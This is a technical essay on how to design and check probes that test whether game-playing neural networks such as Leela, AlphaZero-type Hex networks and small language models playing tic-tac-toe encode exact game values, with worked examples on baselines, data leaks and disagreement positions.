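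Because the labels are exact, a wrong label can't explain a probe's error. If a probe classifies a drawn king-and-pawn position as a win, either the probe or the network's representation has failed. The pattern of errors can suggest which. For example, the errors might cluster in positions with the pawn on the a- or h-file, many of which are drawn but would be won with the pawn on another file. In that case, the network might have learned a rule for ordinary pawns and applied it too widely.

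Such an error can be large, as an example from Leela shows. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows the network's move preferences from layer to layer in chess puzzles. In one puzzle, the player to move can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen, but the network gives that player an 82.3% chance of losing. After the sacrifice, it gives the same player a 100% chance of winning. A probe for exact value could test whether some layer already groups the position before the sacrifice with the wins.

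### Connection patterns in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) used similar probes on AlphaZero-type networks for nine-by-nine Hex. The networks came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), and the main one has eight layers of 512 neurons. The study reports 21 training checkpoints, although its appendix lists 20 for this network.

The probes had to detect whether a board contained a particular pattern, such as a bridge. For each of nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. They placed the pattern at different points and added enemy stones at random. The boards without the pattern had matching numbers of stones, placed at random.

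As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way and trained new probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. These boards contain the same information as the real ones, but their patterns have no meaning in Hex. Selectivity is the original probe's accuracy on the real boards minus the new probe's accuracy on the shuffled ones. If those accuracies were 90% and 65%, the selectivity would be 25 percentage points.

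The researchers also made two versions of each pattern. In the short-term version, chains connect the pattern to the edges, so using it correctly wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone on the board. Probes found short-term patterns most accurately in the last layers and long-term patterns in the middle ones. The result was the same in networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that short-term patterns may require information from the whole board or may matter more directly for the next move.

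If exact values behave similarly, the best layer for reading them could depend on how close the game is to its end. A single curve for all positions would obscure this, so the researcher should also plot the scores by distance from the end of the game.

Lovering and colleagues then tested whether the agents could use the patterns. They used 100 boards per pattern, on which the agent could win only by making the right connecting moves. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns. It was worse at avoiding cells that can't affect the result, and filled them in about a quarter of the relevant tests. Such moves aren't necessarily mistakes by exact value. In one published example, Black's value estimate was close to 1 after every move, and the agent often took longer than necessary to win.

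Performance on these tests began to improve before probe accuracy did. The researchers think that the tree search finds the patterns first and the network then learns them from the search. Early in training, an agent might therefore play an ending well even though a probe finds little trace of the patterns in its network.

The labels in this study are not exact values, because the owner of a bridge may still lose the game. In the short-term version, a board with a helpful pattern is a win for the pattern's owner, but a board without one could be a win for either player.

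Jones's networks would nevertheless suit a direct test. Jones trained about 200 of them on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, saved 2,800 snapshots in total and published the models. MoHex can play perfectly on all these board sizes, and labels for the smaller boards would take little computation.

### Minimax labels in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan come closest to a direct probe for exact values, though in language models rather than AlphaZero-type networks. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose tic-tac-toe moves from a written description of the board, rewarding correct answers. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so the researchers could solve all of them.

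One set of probes predicts the "strategic situation" of a position. A program calculates the exact value and sorts the unfinished positions into four categories:

- "Guaranteed Win" if the player to move wins with perfect play.
- "Must Block" if the player has no forced win and the opponent threatens to complete a line.
- "Draw" if the opponent has no such threat and the exact value is 0.
- "To Play" if the opponent has no such threat but the position is lost.

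Only the first category contains every position with one exact value and no others. "Must Block" includes both draws and losses. If the opponent has one threat, blocking it may prevent a loss, but if the opponent has two, the position is lost.

Nagar and Tan measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random position in a category above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the middle layer of the largest model, a linear probe reached an average AUC of 0.686 before the model was trained and 0.684 afterwards. A probe that was a small neural network reached 0.75 before and 0.73 afterwards.

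These scores are low but not due to chance. In a separate test, another linear probe reached an AUC of 0.65 with the real labels and at most 0.56 across 999 random shufflings of them.

Training raised the model's share of best moves from 8% to about 72%, but the probe became no better at identifying the strategic situation. From the start, it could perfectly identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Nagar and Tan conclude that the training changed which information dominates the model's activations without adding new concepts.

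The result is only suggestive for exact values, partly because the categories are mixed. The researchers also recorded activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote out its reasoning, so the probes would miss anything it computed while writing. Relabelling the 4,520 unfinished positions as plain wins, draws and losses would fix the mixed categories, and the program that assigns the categories already computes those values.

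## What else can produce a high probe score

A probe could label 95% of new positions correctly even if the network doesn't compute the exact value. One label may be very common, simple features of the board may predict the result, or the test positions may resemble the training positions too closely. A powerful probe could also work out the result by itself. A researcher can check all of these explanations without changing anything in the network.

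### Unequal classes

In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions that Haque and colleagues tested are draws, so a probe that always predicts "win" is right 96.6% of the time. A probe that correctly classifies 99% of the wins but only 40% of the draws has an accuracy of 0.966 × 0.99 + 0.034 × 0.40, or 97.0%, which is just 0.4 percentage points higher.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, shows the difference more clearly. The constant answer scores 50% and the other probe 69.5%. The researcher can also sample equal numbers of wins and draws, as McGrath and colleagues did with positive and negative examples of their yes-or-no concepts.

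However, a score on a balanced sample doesn't carry over to the original mix of wins and draws. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of the wins and 95% of the draws. On the full queen-against-rook set, it would correctly predict a draw in 3.2% of all positions and wrongly predict one in another 4.8%, so most of its draw predictions would be wrong.

In some endings, almost every position has the same result. Thiel's *Chess endgame statistics* describes king and rook against king as won except for a few clearly drawn positions. A balanced sample from this ending would mainly test whether a probe can spot those exceptions, such as positions where Black can capture the rook at once.

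Numerical labels have a similar problem if most of them lie close together. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, a probe predicted the white player's rating with an average error of 150 points. The same kind of probe on an untrained network had an error of only 215 points, because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900. The difference was much clearer when the probes had to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050, with an accuracy of 90.5% for the trained network and 69.3% for the untrained one. Distances to mate can also bunch together, so an average error in moves is hard to interpret without the error of a constant guess for comparison.

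### Simple cues

A simple cue may predict the classes even if they are about equal in size. In Maarten's forum thread, the programmer tpetzke counted the results in king and pawn against king from the point of view of the player to move, and found 62,642 wins, 49,052 losses and 53,982 draws. His count has 412 fewer draws than Maarten's table, too few to matter here. The most common result, a win, covers only 38% of the positions. But who has the pawn is again a useful cue, since answering "win" when that player is to move and "loss" otherwise is right 67% of the time.

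Cues about the squares do better. The forum post *The Poor Man's KP Bitbase* argues that one can "almost solve" this ending without knowing where the white king is. In its example, the pawn is on a5 and the black king on c6. This is nearly always a draw, though the post claims it is a draw wherever the white king stands. If the white king is on b8 and White is to move, the pawn advances to a6 and a7, where the king protects it, and then promotes. A probe has to get such exceptions right to show that a layer holds more than the cue.

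Chess players also have rules for clear wins. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, White generally wins if the white king guards every square in front of the pawn, or if the black king is too far away to catch it. The hand-written rules that Maarten started from are similar and decide about a third of the legal positions. Someone who applied them and answered "White wins" everywhere else would be right 74.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always answering "White wins". A probe score of 75% on the whole table would therefore be almost no evidence that the network encodes more than these rules.

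Researchers can check for this by training a second model on the cues alone, with the same positions and labels. If the sample mixes endings, the cues should include the piece count, because a queen nearly always wins against a bare king. The second model should be able to combine cues, since a pawn's rank matters more when the pawn is about to promote and its owner is to move. A decision tree can do this by applying a series of tests to simple features. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) describes such trees for the tablebase of a Chinese board game, where a tree takes less space than the full table.

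For king and pawn against king, the researcher can calculate the best accuracy any model could achieve from the pawn square, black king square and side to move, without training one. There are 24 × 64 × 2 = 3,072 combinations of these cues. For each combination, the researcher counts the wins and draws in the table and predicts the more common result. The best achievable accuracy is the share of positions predicted correctly.

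Another check keeps the activations and changes the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models, where a state's place in a chain of reasoning can alone predict success. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same place and trained new probes, which could learn only the success rate at each place. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

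For the pawn ending, one could group positions by pawn rank and side to move and shuffle the results within each group. If the probe does no better with the real results than with the shuffled ones, its score reflects only how often positions in each group are won.

A third option is to leave out the easy cases. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a linear probe that identified the pieces on a chessboard with an F1 score of 0.99. Many squares are easy to predict because they are empty or still hold their original piece. The score was 0.98 without these squares, so the easy cases did not explain the result.

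### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison with simple cues into a single number. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the network's full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom. The probe's result is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

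Suppose the ceiling is 1. A probe that scores 0.97 over a floor of 0.90 recovers (0.97 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 70% of the headroom. A probe that scores 0.80 over a floor of 0.55 recovers (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 56%. The first probe is also better by this measure, but its lead is less secure because its share is more sensitive to small errors in accuracy. Lowering its accuracy by 0.01 would reduce its share by ten points, to 60%, while the same change would reduce the second probe's share by only about two points.

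The share becomes too unstable to use when almost no headroom is left. This happens in the ending of rook against bare king, where simple rules already label nearly every position correctly.

Garg applied the method to Othello-GPT with three sets of simple inputs, each including the one before. None accounts for flipped discs. The table shows the floors and how much of the headroom the probes recover with the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

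| Inputs for the floor | Floor | Linear probe (0.74) | Nonlinear probe (0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% |
| Also whether one of the last four moves was there, who made it, and the distance to the last move | 0.66 | 24% | 68% |
| Also who placed a disc there, and how long ago | 0.80 | −30% | 45% |

The −30% reflects the earlier finding that disc placement alone accounts for this probe's accuracy. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92%.

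Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study, so their scores are probably too low. But even the best linear probe in *Emergent World Representations* reached 79.6% with the black-and-white labels, which is no better than the highest floor.

The table also shows that the same nonlinear probe on the same network recovers either 72% or 45% of the headroom, depending on the choice of floor. Garg therefore recommends choosing the inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors if there is no obvious choice. In the pawn ending, for example, a probe with 85% accuracy would recover 54% of the headroom above the constant answer, but 41% of the headroom above Maarten's hand-written rules.

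The inputs for the floor must omit part of the position. A flexible model that receives all three squares and the side to move could learn the whole pawn ending, which would leave no headroom. A model that is too weak sets the floor too low and makes the probe look better. Garg tries linear models, small neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, and keeps whichever does best on separate validation data.

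A layer may also drop a simple cue that it no longer needs. A probe on that layer can then score below the floor even though the layer holds information that the cues lack. To test for this, one can train a probe on the cues and activations together and measure how much higher it scores than a probe on the cues alone.

### Why the ceiling is 1, and why a linear probe may not reach it

If two positions produce the same input but have different labels, no model can get both right, so the ceiling is below 1. This doesn't happen with tablebase values and AlphaZero, because piece placement and the side to move determine the label, and AlphaZero's input includes both. If the input left out the side to move, the two versions of the e5 position would produce the same input, and the best possible accuracy on that pair would be 50%.

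The fifty-move rule can lower the maximum probe score. Standard Syzygy labels ignore the current fifty-move counter, so the input still determines them. But if a researcher corrects the labels for the counter in real games and then sets the counter to zero in every input, two positions with different labels could produce the same input, and a probe couldn't tell them apart.

Probe scores are easier to interpret for exact values than for labels such as player strength. Nobody knows how accurately anyone could tell from a game's moves whether a player is rated below 1550 or above 2050, so it's hard to tell how good an accuracy of 90.5% is. With exact values, any shortfall from a perfect score comes from the network or the probe.

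The ceiling of 1 applies to the best possible function of the input, however complicated. A linear probe can fall short of it, as with the four king-and-pawn positions in the first section, and the penalty on large weights can lower the probe's score further. If a linear probe recovers 60% of the headroom, the layer may still contain the information needed for the other 40%, in a form the probe can't extract.

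### Leaks between training and test positions

A probe can do well on a test position because it has trained on a near-copy. The mirror image of the e5 example, with the kings on d5 and d7 and the pawn on d4, has the same value. Stockfish's source code and Maarten's table each store only one of the two.

Endings without pawns also keep their value when the board is rotated, so a queen against rook position usually has eight versions. If a researcher randomly assigns 70% of all positions to the training set, the chance that none of a test position's other seven versions is in that set is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600.

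Swapping the colours can create an even closer copy of a position. If the pieces and the side to move change colour and the board is rotated 180 degrees, AlphaZero's input can stay the same except for the grid that marks which colour is to move.

The remedy is to put all versions of a position in the same set, either training or test. Haque and colleagues went further and counted symmetric positions as one. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the positions' text codes, which would not catch mirror images. This probably mattered little in their data, because mirror images are rare in collections of human games.

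Positions from the same game are another source of leaks, since a single move leaves most of the board unchanged. *Emergent World Representations* split pairs of activations and labels at random, so neighbouring positions could end up in both the training and test sets. Later studies used separate games for training and testing. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* used 10,000 games for each. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) tested its Othello probes on 1,000 separate games and still found high accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

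Garg also separated the games. A nonlinear probe with black-and-white labels then scored 89%, compared with up to 98.3% in the original study. The gap can't be attributed to the leak alone, because Garg's probe had much less training data.

A random split is an especially easy test here because a tablebase contains every neighbour of every position. Moving a king by one square often leaves the result unchanged, so the probe can score well by repeating the label of a similar training position. A stricter test holds out a whole region of positions. For example, the probe could be trained on positions with pawns on the a-, b- and d-files and tested on positions with pawns on the c-file.

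This test can be too strict for a probe that reads the whole board, because such a probe has separate weights for each square. Its training positions have no pawns on the c-file, so it could not learn how to weight activations that respond to a pawn there. It might fail even if the network represents the value the same way on every file. A probe that reads each channel's average over the board is less affected.

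### A probe that learns the game

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a score can come from the probe itself. Their probes predicted the grammatical category of words, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. As a control, they gave every word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its category.

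A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real categories and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The selectivity was therefore 4.5 points for the neural network and 26.0 for the linear probe. The neural network scored slightly higher on the real categories, but its score revealed less about ELMo.

In the same way, a large probe could memorise the results of a small chess ending, such as the 196,608 entries in Maarten's table. A neural-network probe with 1,000 hidden units on one layer of AlphaZero would have more than 16 million weights. If the layer encodes where the pieces are, such a probe has more than enough weights to store the results.

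*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that does store them. It reads distances to mate from a table that its builder calculated in advance by retrograde analysis, which lets it play perfectly and force mate from all 175,168 legal positions with a king and rook against a king. A related network with hand-written rules forced mate against every defence from only 8.66% of those positions.

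Hewitt and Liang improved selectivity by using very small hidden layers, stronger penalties on the weights or, when the probe predicted word categories, fewer training examples. Stopping training early did not reliably help, and neither did dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the probe's size made little difference to its accuracy, so a smaller one would have worked almost as well.

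In chess, McGrath and colleagues used a random number as the target for one control. If every position has its own random number, no probe can predict the numbers for new positions, so this control can't show how well a probe memorises. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control labels are unnecessary when no test word appears in training. Whole chess positions can meet that condition, but parts of them recur constantly.

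A more useful control would assign a random result to each pair of pawn square and black king square. There are at most 1,536 such pairs, so 28,000 training positions would include about 18 examples of each. If the probe predicted these random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score on the real labels could also come from memorising pairs. Lovering and colleagues used shuffled boards as another kind of control for Hex.

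Researchers disagree about selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read activations from an untrained model. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity favours simple probes, which may miss what a network encodes.

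A powerful enough probe could score highly by computing the exact game value itself from any layer that preserves the position, even if the network had learned nothing about chess.

The most direct check is again to compare the result with that of an untrained network. In *Emergent World Representations*, the nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer of the trained network and 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained one. The probe therefore needed the trained network's activations to recover the board accurately.

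*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* reports that probes for player strength became more accurate in the deeper layers of untrained networks, but does not explain why. Even if a probe scores clearly higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, it may have found only the network's own value estimate rather than the exact game value.

### Positions outside the sample

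A probe score applies to the kind of position in the sample. A uniform sample from a tablebase contains many positions that players would rarely reach. In king and pawn against king, the sample includes many positions where the black king is too far away to stop the pawn. These are easy to label, so they can raise the score.

A network evaluates positions that arise during search as well as those that occur in games. *Giraffe* (2015), a chess program with neural networks, used positions from games to train its evaluation but sampled positions from inside the search to train the network that guides the search. The two sets have different distributions. AlphaZero uses one network both to evaluate positions and to guide the search, and most of the positions it evaluates occur only inside the search. A researcher can therefore report separate probe scores for positions from the table, from games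 and from searches.

Ready-made collections are often selective too. *Connect-4 Pons-labelled policy eval* contains 6,705 positions in which the player to move can reach at least two different results. This is useful for testing moves, but it leaves no lost positions for training a value probe, because every move from a lost position loses.

In *John's Connect Four Playground*, Tromp describes an older collection of 67,557 eight-disc positions, which excludes positions where the game is over or the next move is forced. Every position has the same number of discs and the same player to move, so neither can help the probe. But a good score on this set would not show that the probe works on fuller boards.

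A harder test is to train a probe on one ending and test it on another, such as training on pawn against pawn and testing on pawn against rook without adjusting the probe's weights. Cues that work in one ending often fail in another, so the floor has to be measured on the same transfer. Garg gives an example from language models. A model given only the wording of statements could tell true number comparisons from false ones with at least 97% accuracy. When it was trained on those comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, no better than guessing. Probes on a language model's activations scored 97% on the same transfer.

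The same cue can also predict opposite results in different endings. Having the pawn suggests a possible win in king and pawn against king, but in pawn against queen the player with the pawn usually loses. A floor trained on the first ending could fall far below chance on the second, and the headroom formula would then be misleading. Garg compares the raw scores in such cases.

If a probe trained on one ending fails on another, the network may represent the value differently in the two endings, or the probe may have relied on a cue that works only in the first. Training one probe on both endings can help decide between these explanations. If a single set of weights then works well on new positions from both, the network has a shared representation, and the first probe missed it because it was trained on only one ending.

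## Telling the exact value apart from the network's own estimate

The value head computes its estimate from the hidden layers, so those layers must contain the estimate in some form. If the estimate is nearly always right, a probe trained on exact values can score highly by finding only the estimate.

### A worked case in Hex

Hex has no draws, so a positive value estimate means "win" and a negative one means "loss". Suppose a network's estimates agree with the solver on 9,500 of 10,000 Hex positions. The network is certainly wrong on the other 500, the disagreement positions, because the solver's values are exact. A chess network that disagrees with Stockfish might still be right, because Stockfish's evaluation is also an estimate.

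A probe that copies the network's verdict scores 95% overall and 0% on the 500 disagreement positions. Suppose a second probe scores 96% overall and is right on 200 of those 500. It has 9,600 correct answers, so the other 9,400 are among the 9,500 positions where the network's verdict is correct. The second probe therefore differs from the verdict 300 times and is right in 200 of those cases.

| Method | Right on the 9,500 | Right on the 500 | Overall |
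|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the verdict | 9,500 | 0 | 95% |
| Second probe | 9,400 | 200 | 96% |
| Tossing a coin | about 4,750 | about 250 | about 50% |

The two probes have almost the same overall score, but the second one carries information that the network's verdict does not. The score on the disagreement positions isn't enough by itself, because the coin corrects more of the network's errors than the second probe does but is wrong on half of the positions the network judged correctly.

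### Where to put the cut-off

A verdict leaves out the size of the value estimate. Suppose the network's estimates are slightly too high, and 300 of the 10,000 positions have estimates between 0 and 0.1. Of these, 200 are lost and 100 are won. Moving the cut-off for a win from 0 to 0.1 changes all 300 verdicts from win to loss, which corrects 200 and makes 100 wrong. This gives exactly the second probe's score without using the hidden layers.

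A probe should therefore have to predict the exact value better than the network's own value estimate does with its best cut-off. The researcher chooses this cut-off on separate positions with known exact values, so the solver's values are used to adjust the estimate as well as to train the probe.

The difference can be large, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found for language models in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The model always answered "yes", so it was right 50% of the time, because half of the conclusions were valid. A linear probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. But most of this information was also in the model's output. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887, and fitting one cut-off to that gap raised the accuracy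 of its answers to 81%.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish this from two other cases. If the probe ranks the cases well but the output score does not, the layers contain information that the output does not reflect. If neither ranks them well, the layers may not contain the information. They saw the second result in a task about following long paths on a grid, where the output reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

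In chess, an estimate near 0 should count as a draw, so there are two cut-offs, one on each side of 0. Neither has an obvious place, because the value head learns to predict an expected result. The eight estimates that Haque and colleagues published for four winning and four drawing moves show how much the choice matters:

- If a win starts at 0.5, four estimates contradict the exact value: the wins rated 0.348, 0.271 and 0.105, and the draw rated 0.914.
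- If a win starts at 0.25, three do: the win rated 0.105, and the draws rated 0.914 and 0.283.

Lowering the cut-off removes two positions from the disagreement set and adds another, even though the network and the exact values haven't changed. The win rated 0.105 and the draw rated 0.914 are a more serious problem, since no cut-off classifies both correctly. Researchers should choose the cut-offs before looking at any probe scores, then check whether the conclusion holds for a few other cut-offs.

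### Two probes on the same activations

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the language model will choose.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model Qwen 2.5 7B was right 58.8% of the time. The probe for the correct option was right 80.1% of the time and agreed with the model on 61.8% of the questions. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the model was right 90.9% of the time, the probe did no better, and the two agreed on 98.5% of the questions. The probe's accuracy on ARC-Challenge alone doesn't show whether it found the correct answer or the model's answer.

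The same design works for Hex:

1. Record the exact value and the network's verdict for every position.
2. Train one probe on the exact values and another on the verdicts, using the same layer, positions and penalty on large weights.
3. Train a model on simple cues, such as which cells near the centre are occupied, to predict the exact value.
4. Compare all three on the same new disagreement positions, and check how many correct verdicts each one spoils.

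The verdict probe is needed because a linear probe may copy the network's verdict imperfectly. If it reproduces the verdict in only 94% of the 500 disagreement positions, it gets the exact value right in the other 30 by accident. The exact-value probe then has to beat 30 rather than 0. If the cue model gets 150 right without overturning more correct verdicts than the exact-value probe does, the exact-value probe's score of 200 is much less impressive.

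The training set needs agreement positions as well as disagreement positions. In Hex, the exact value of a disagreement position is always the opposite of the network's verdict, so a probe trained only on these positions could score 100% by finding the verdict and reversing it.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Masked by Consensus*. They tested whether a language model's hidden states predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's hidden states do. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and over all questions a model's own states had little or no advantage. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these questions, a model's own states predicted correctness about 5% better for factual questions, but no better for mathematical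 ones.

The layer may still contain the exact value even if the exact-value probe does no better than the verdict probe. The two sets of labels differ in only 5% of the Hex positions, so a probe can match 95% of the exact values by predicting the network's verdict. One remedy is to count each position where the labels differ 19 times in training. These positions then have the same total weight as the rest, and copying the verdict gives a weighted accuracy of only 50%. With any more weight on them, reversing the verdict would score better than copying it.

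### A better evaluation or a learned correction

If the exact-value probe clearly beats the verdict probe, the cue model and the value estimate with its best cut-off, some layer of the network may separate won from lost positions more accurately than the value head does. The later layers would then lose or fail to use part of that information.

But the probe may also have learned to correct the network. Suppose a network overrates positions in which it has many stones near the centre. A hidden layer can contain both the network's estimate and the locations of the stones, so the probe can subtract a little from the estimate for every central stone. Training on the solver's labels determines how much the probe subtracts, and nothing in the network makes this correction.

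One way to separate these explanations is to train a linear model on the network's value estimate and the raw board. If this model corrects as many of the network's errors as the probe does, without turning more correct estimates into errors, a learned correction is enough to explain the probe's success. A stricter comparison replaces the raw board with the activations of an untrained network.

Another test is to train the probe only on positions that the network judges correctly. The network's verdict matches every training label, so the probe has no examples of errors to learn to correct. If the probe still correctly labels many positions that the network misjudges, and more of them than the verdict probe and a cue model trained on the same positions, the layer probably contains a different evaluation from the one the network outputs.

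*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a similar split. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on easy questions in prompts where the models answered reliably, then tested them on harder questions in prompts containing "Bob". The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the correct answer. These models could still answer correctly in other prompts, whereas a Hex network may make a mistake because no layer has computed the right answer, so the same test could well fail there.

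Even when a probe's predictions really differ from the network's output, they may not be close to the exact value. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports that language models' outputs and probes for truth disagree mostly when one of them is uncertain. Combining the two was sometimes more accurate than using either alone, as expected of two imperfect estimates with partly different errors. For game networks, it therefore makes sense to report the probe's score separately on positions where the network is confidently wrong, such as lost positions with an estimate above 0.5.

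A researcher can rule out a learned correction by applying the network's own output head to an earlier layer instead of fitting a probe. This calculation doesn't use the exact values, so no correction can be learned from them.

### Finding enough errors

A strong network may be wrong on 0.1% of positions rather than 5%. Finding 500 positions where its estimate disagrees with the exact value then takes about 500,000 labels. Tablebases can supply these labels quickly, but a Hex solver that needs ten seconds per position would take 58 days on one processor.

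Smaller samples give very imprecise estimates of a probe's accuracy. If a probe is right on 8 of 20 disagreement positions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 64%. If it is right on 200 of 500, the range is 36% to 44%.

Weaker checkpoints make more errors, and Jones's Hex networks come with thousands of checkpoints. Each has its own disagreement positions and needs its own cut-off and verdict probe. The results may not carry over to the finished network. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the probe's AUC was higher than that of the model's own output score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. A series of checkpoints would show whether a probe's advantage also shrinks as a game network improves.

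### Leela's moves, layer by layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also applies a network's own output head to earlier layers, but to read moves rather than values. The network is a Leela transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. For the input and each layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps between them and pass the result to the policy head. This method adapts the "logit lens" for language models and adds no trained weights.

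They first ran a tournament between the resulting 16 players, each always playing its top move. Ratings rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5 (counting from 0), increased only slightly to 1082 by layer 10, and then rose to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. In ordinary play, then, the final output gives better moves than any earlier layer.

The exceptions appeared in 10,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one clearly best line of play. The full network solved 88.6% of them. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had found the solution, but the final output replaced it. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". The recovery rates they published from a later experiment imply that about 450 of the network's roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. Such puzzles also occurred in four other Leela networks.

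In one example, Black wins by giving up a rook for a pawn. The winning move had a probability of 72% at layer 4 and 88% at layer 10, but only 12% in the final output, where a harmless rook check had a higher probability.

The researchers searched about 900,000 puzzles for difficult ones with a forced line of at least three moves, counting both sides. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The table compares the two groups.

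| Measure | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 ranks the right move first | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Final output ranks the right move first | 0%, by definition | 100%, by definition |
| Self-play search visits the right move most | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Average win probability from the value head, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average win probability from the value head, after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

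Using layer 13 instead of the final output would correct about 3,800 of these puzzles but make about 5,500 others wrong. The count of forgotten puzzles includes only those in which the network would have found the rest of the line, so the true gain could be larger. But the final output also did much better in the tournament. No single earlier layer plays better overall, although earlier layers are better on a particular kind of position.

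In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves giving up material, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so the final feed-forward step causes most of the reversals.

An earlier layer could also have ranked the right move first by luck, because a puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of 15 readings is correct. To test this, the researchers cut an attention connection that carries information from the square of the winner's second move to the square of the first. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which layer 13 ranked the right move first and a separate test had found signs of look-ahead. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network. So at least some of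 the earlier solutions depend on information about later moves. The rest could still come from a simple preference for checks and captures.

The researchers also ran Leela's self-play search on the puzzles to see what the policy head would have learned from them. In forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move. The network's final output on these puzzles was therefore wrong by its own training target as well as by the puzzle's solution.

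They suspect a learned preference for safe play, because moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats gain weight in the late layers. To test this, they shifted the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and the same shift recovered 71.7% of the larger forgotten set. Random shifts helped much less. However, with the shift the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift can't only be uncovering solutions the network had already found. A general push towards aggressive moves will also help on puzzles full of sacrifices.

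### From moves to values

The Leela study is good evidence that earlier layers can favour a correct move that the final output doesn't, but it doesn't show that those layers contain the correct value of the position. A layer can favour a queen sacrifice because it gives check, without representing the position as won.

In the forgotten puzzles, the value head generally misses the win as well. Its average estimate for the puzzle position is a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it does rate the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move. But those are two new inputs, each one move later, so the comparison doesn't show how the network evaluates the puzzle position itself.

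The researchers averaged the win probabilities after all legal moves, weighting each by how likely the policy head is to choose that move, and got 23.0%. The value head's estimate is therefore close to the result expected from the network's own move choices, whereas the exact value depends only on the best move.

Puzzle solutions are not exact values either, since most of these positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. But 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, or about 3,900, end in checkmate. A search can prove that a mate is forced with any number of pieces on the board, which would make these positions certain wins. Many would also be disagreement positions, given how low the value head rates forgotten puzzles on average. They would be a good test set for an exact-value probe if the researcher balances them with similar-looking positions in which the sacrifice fails.

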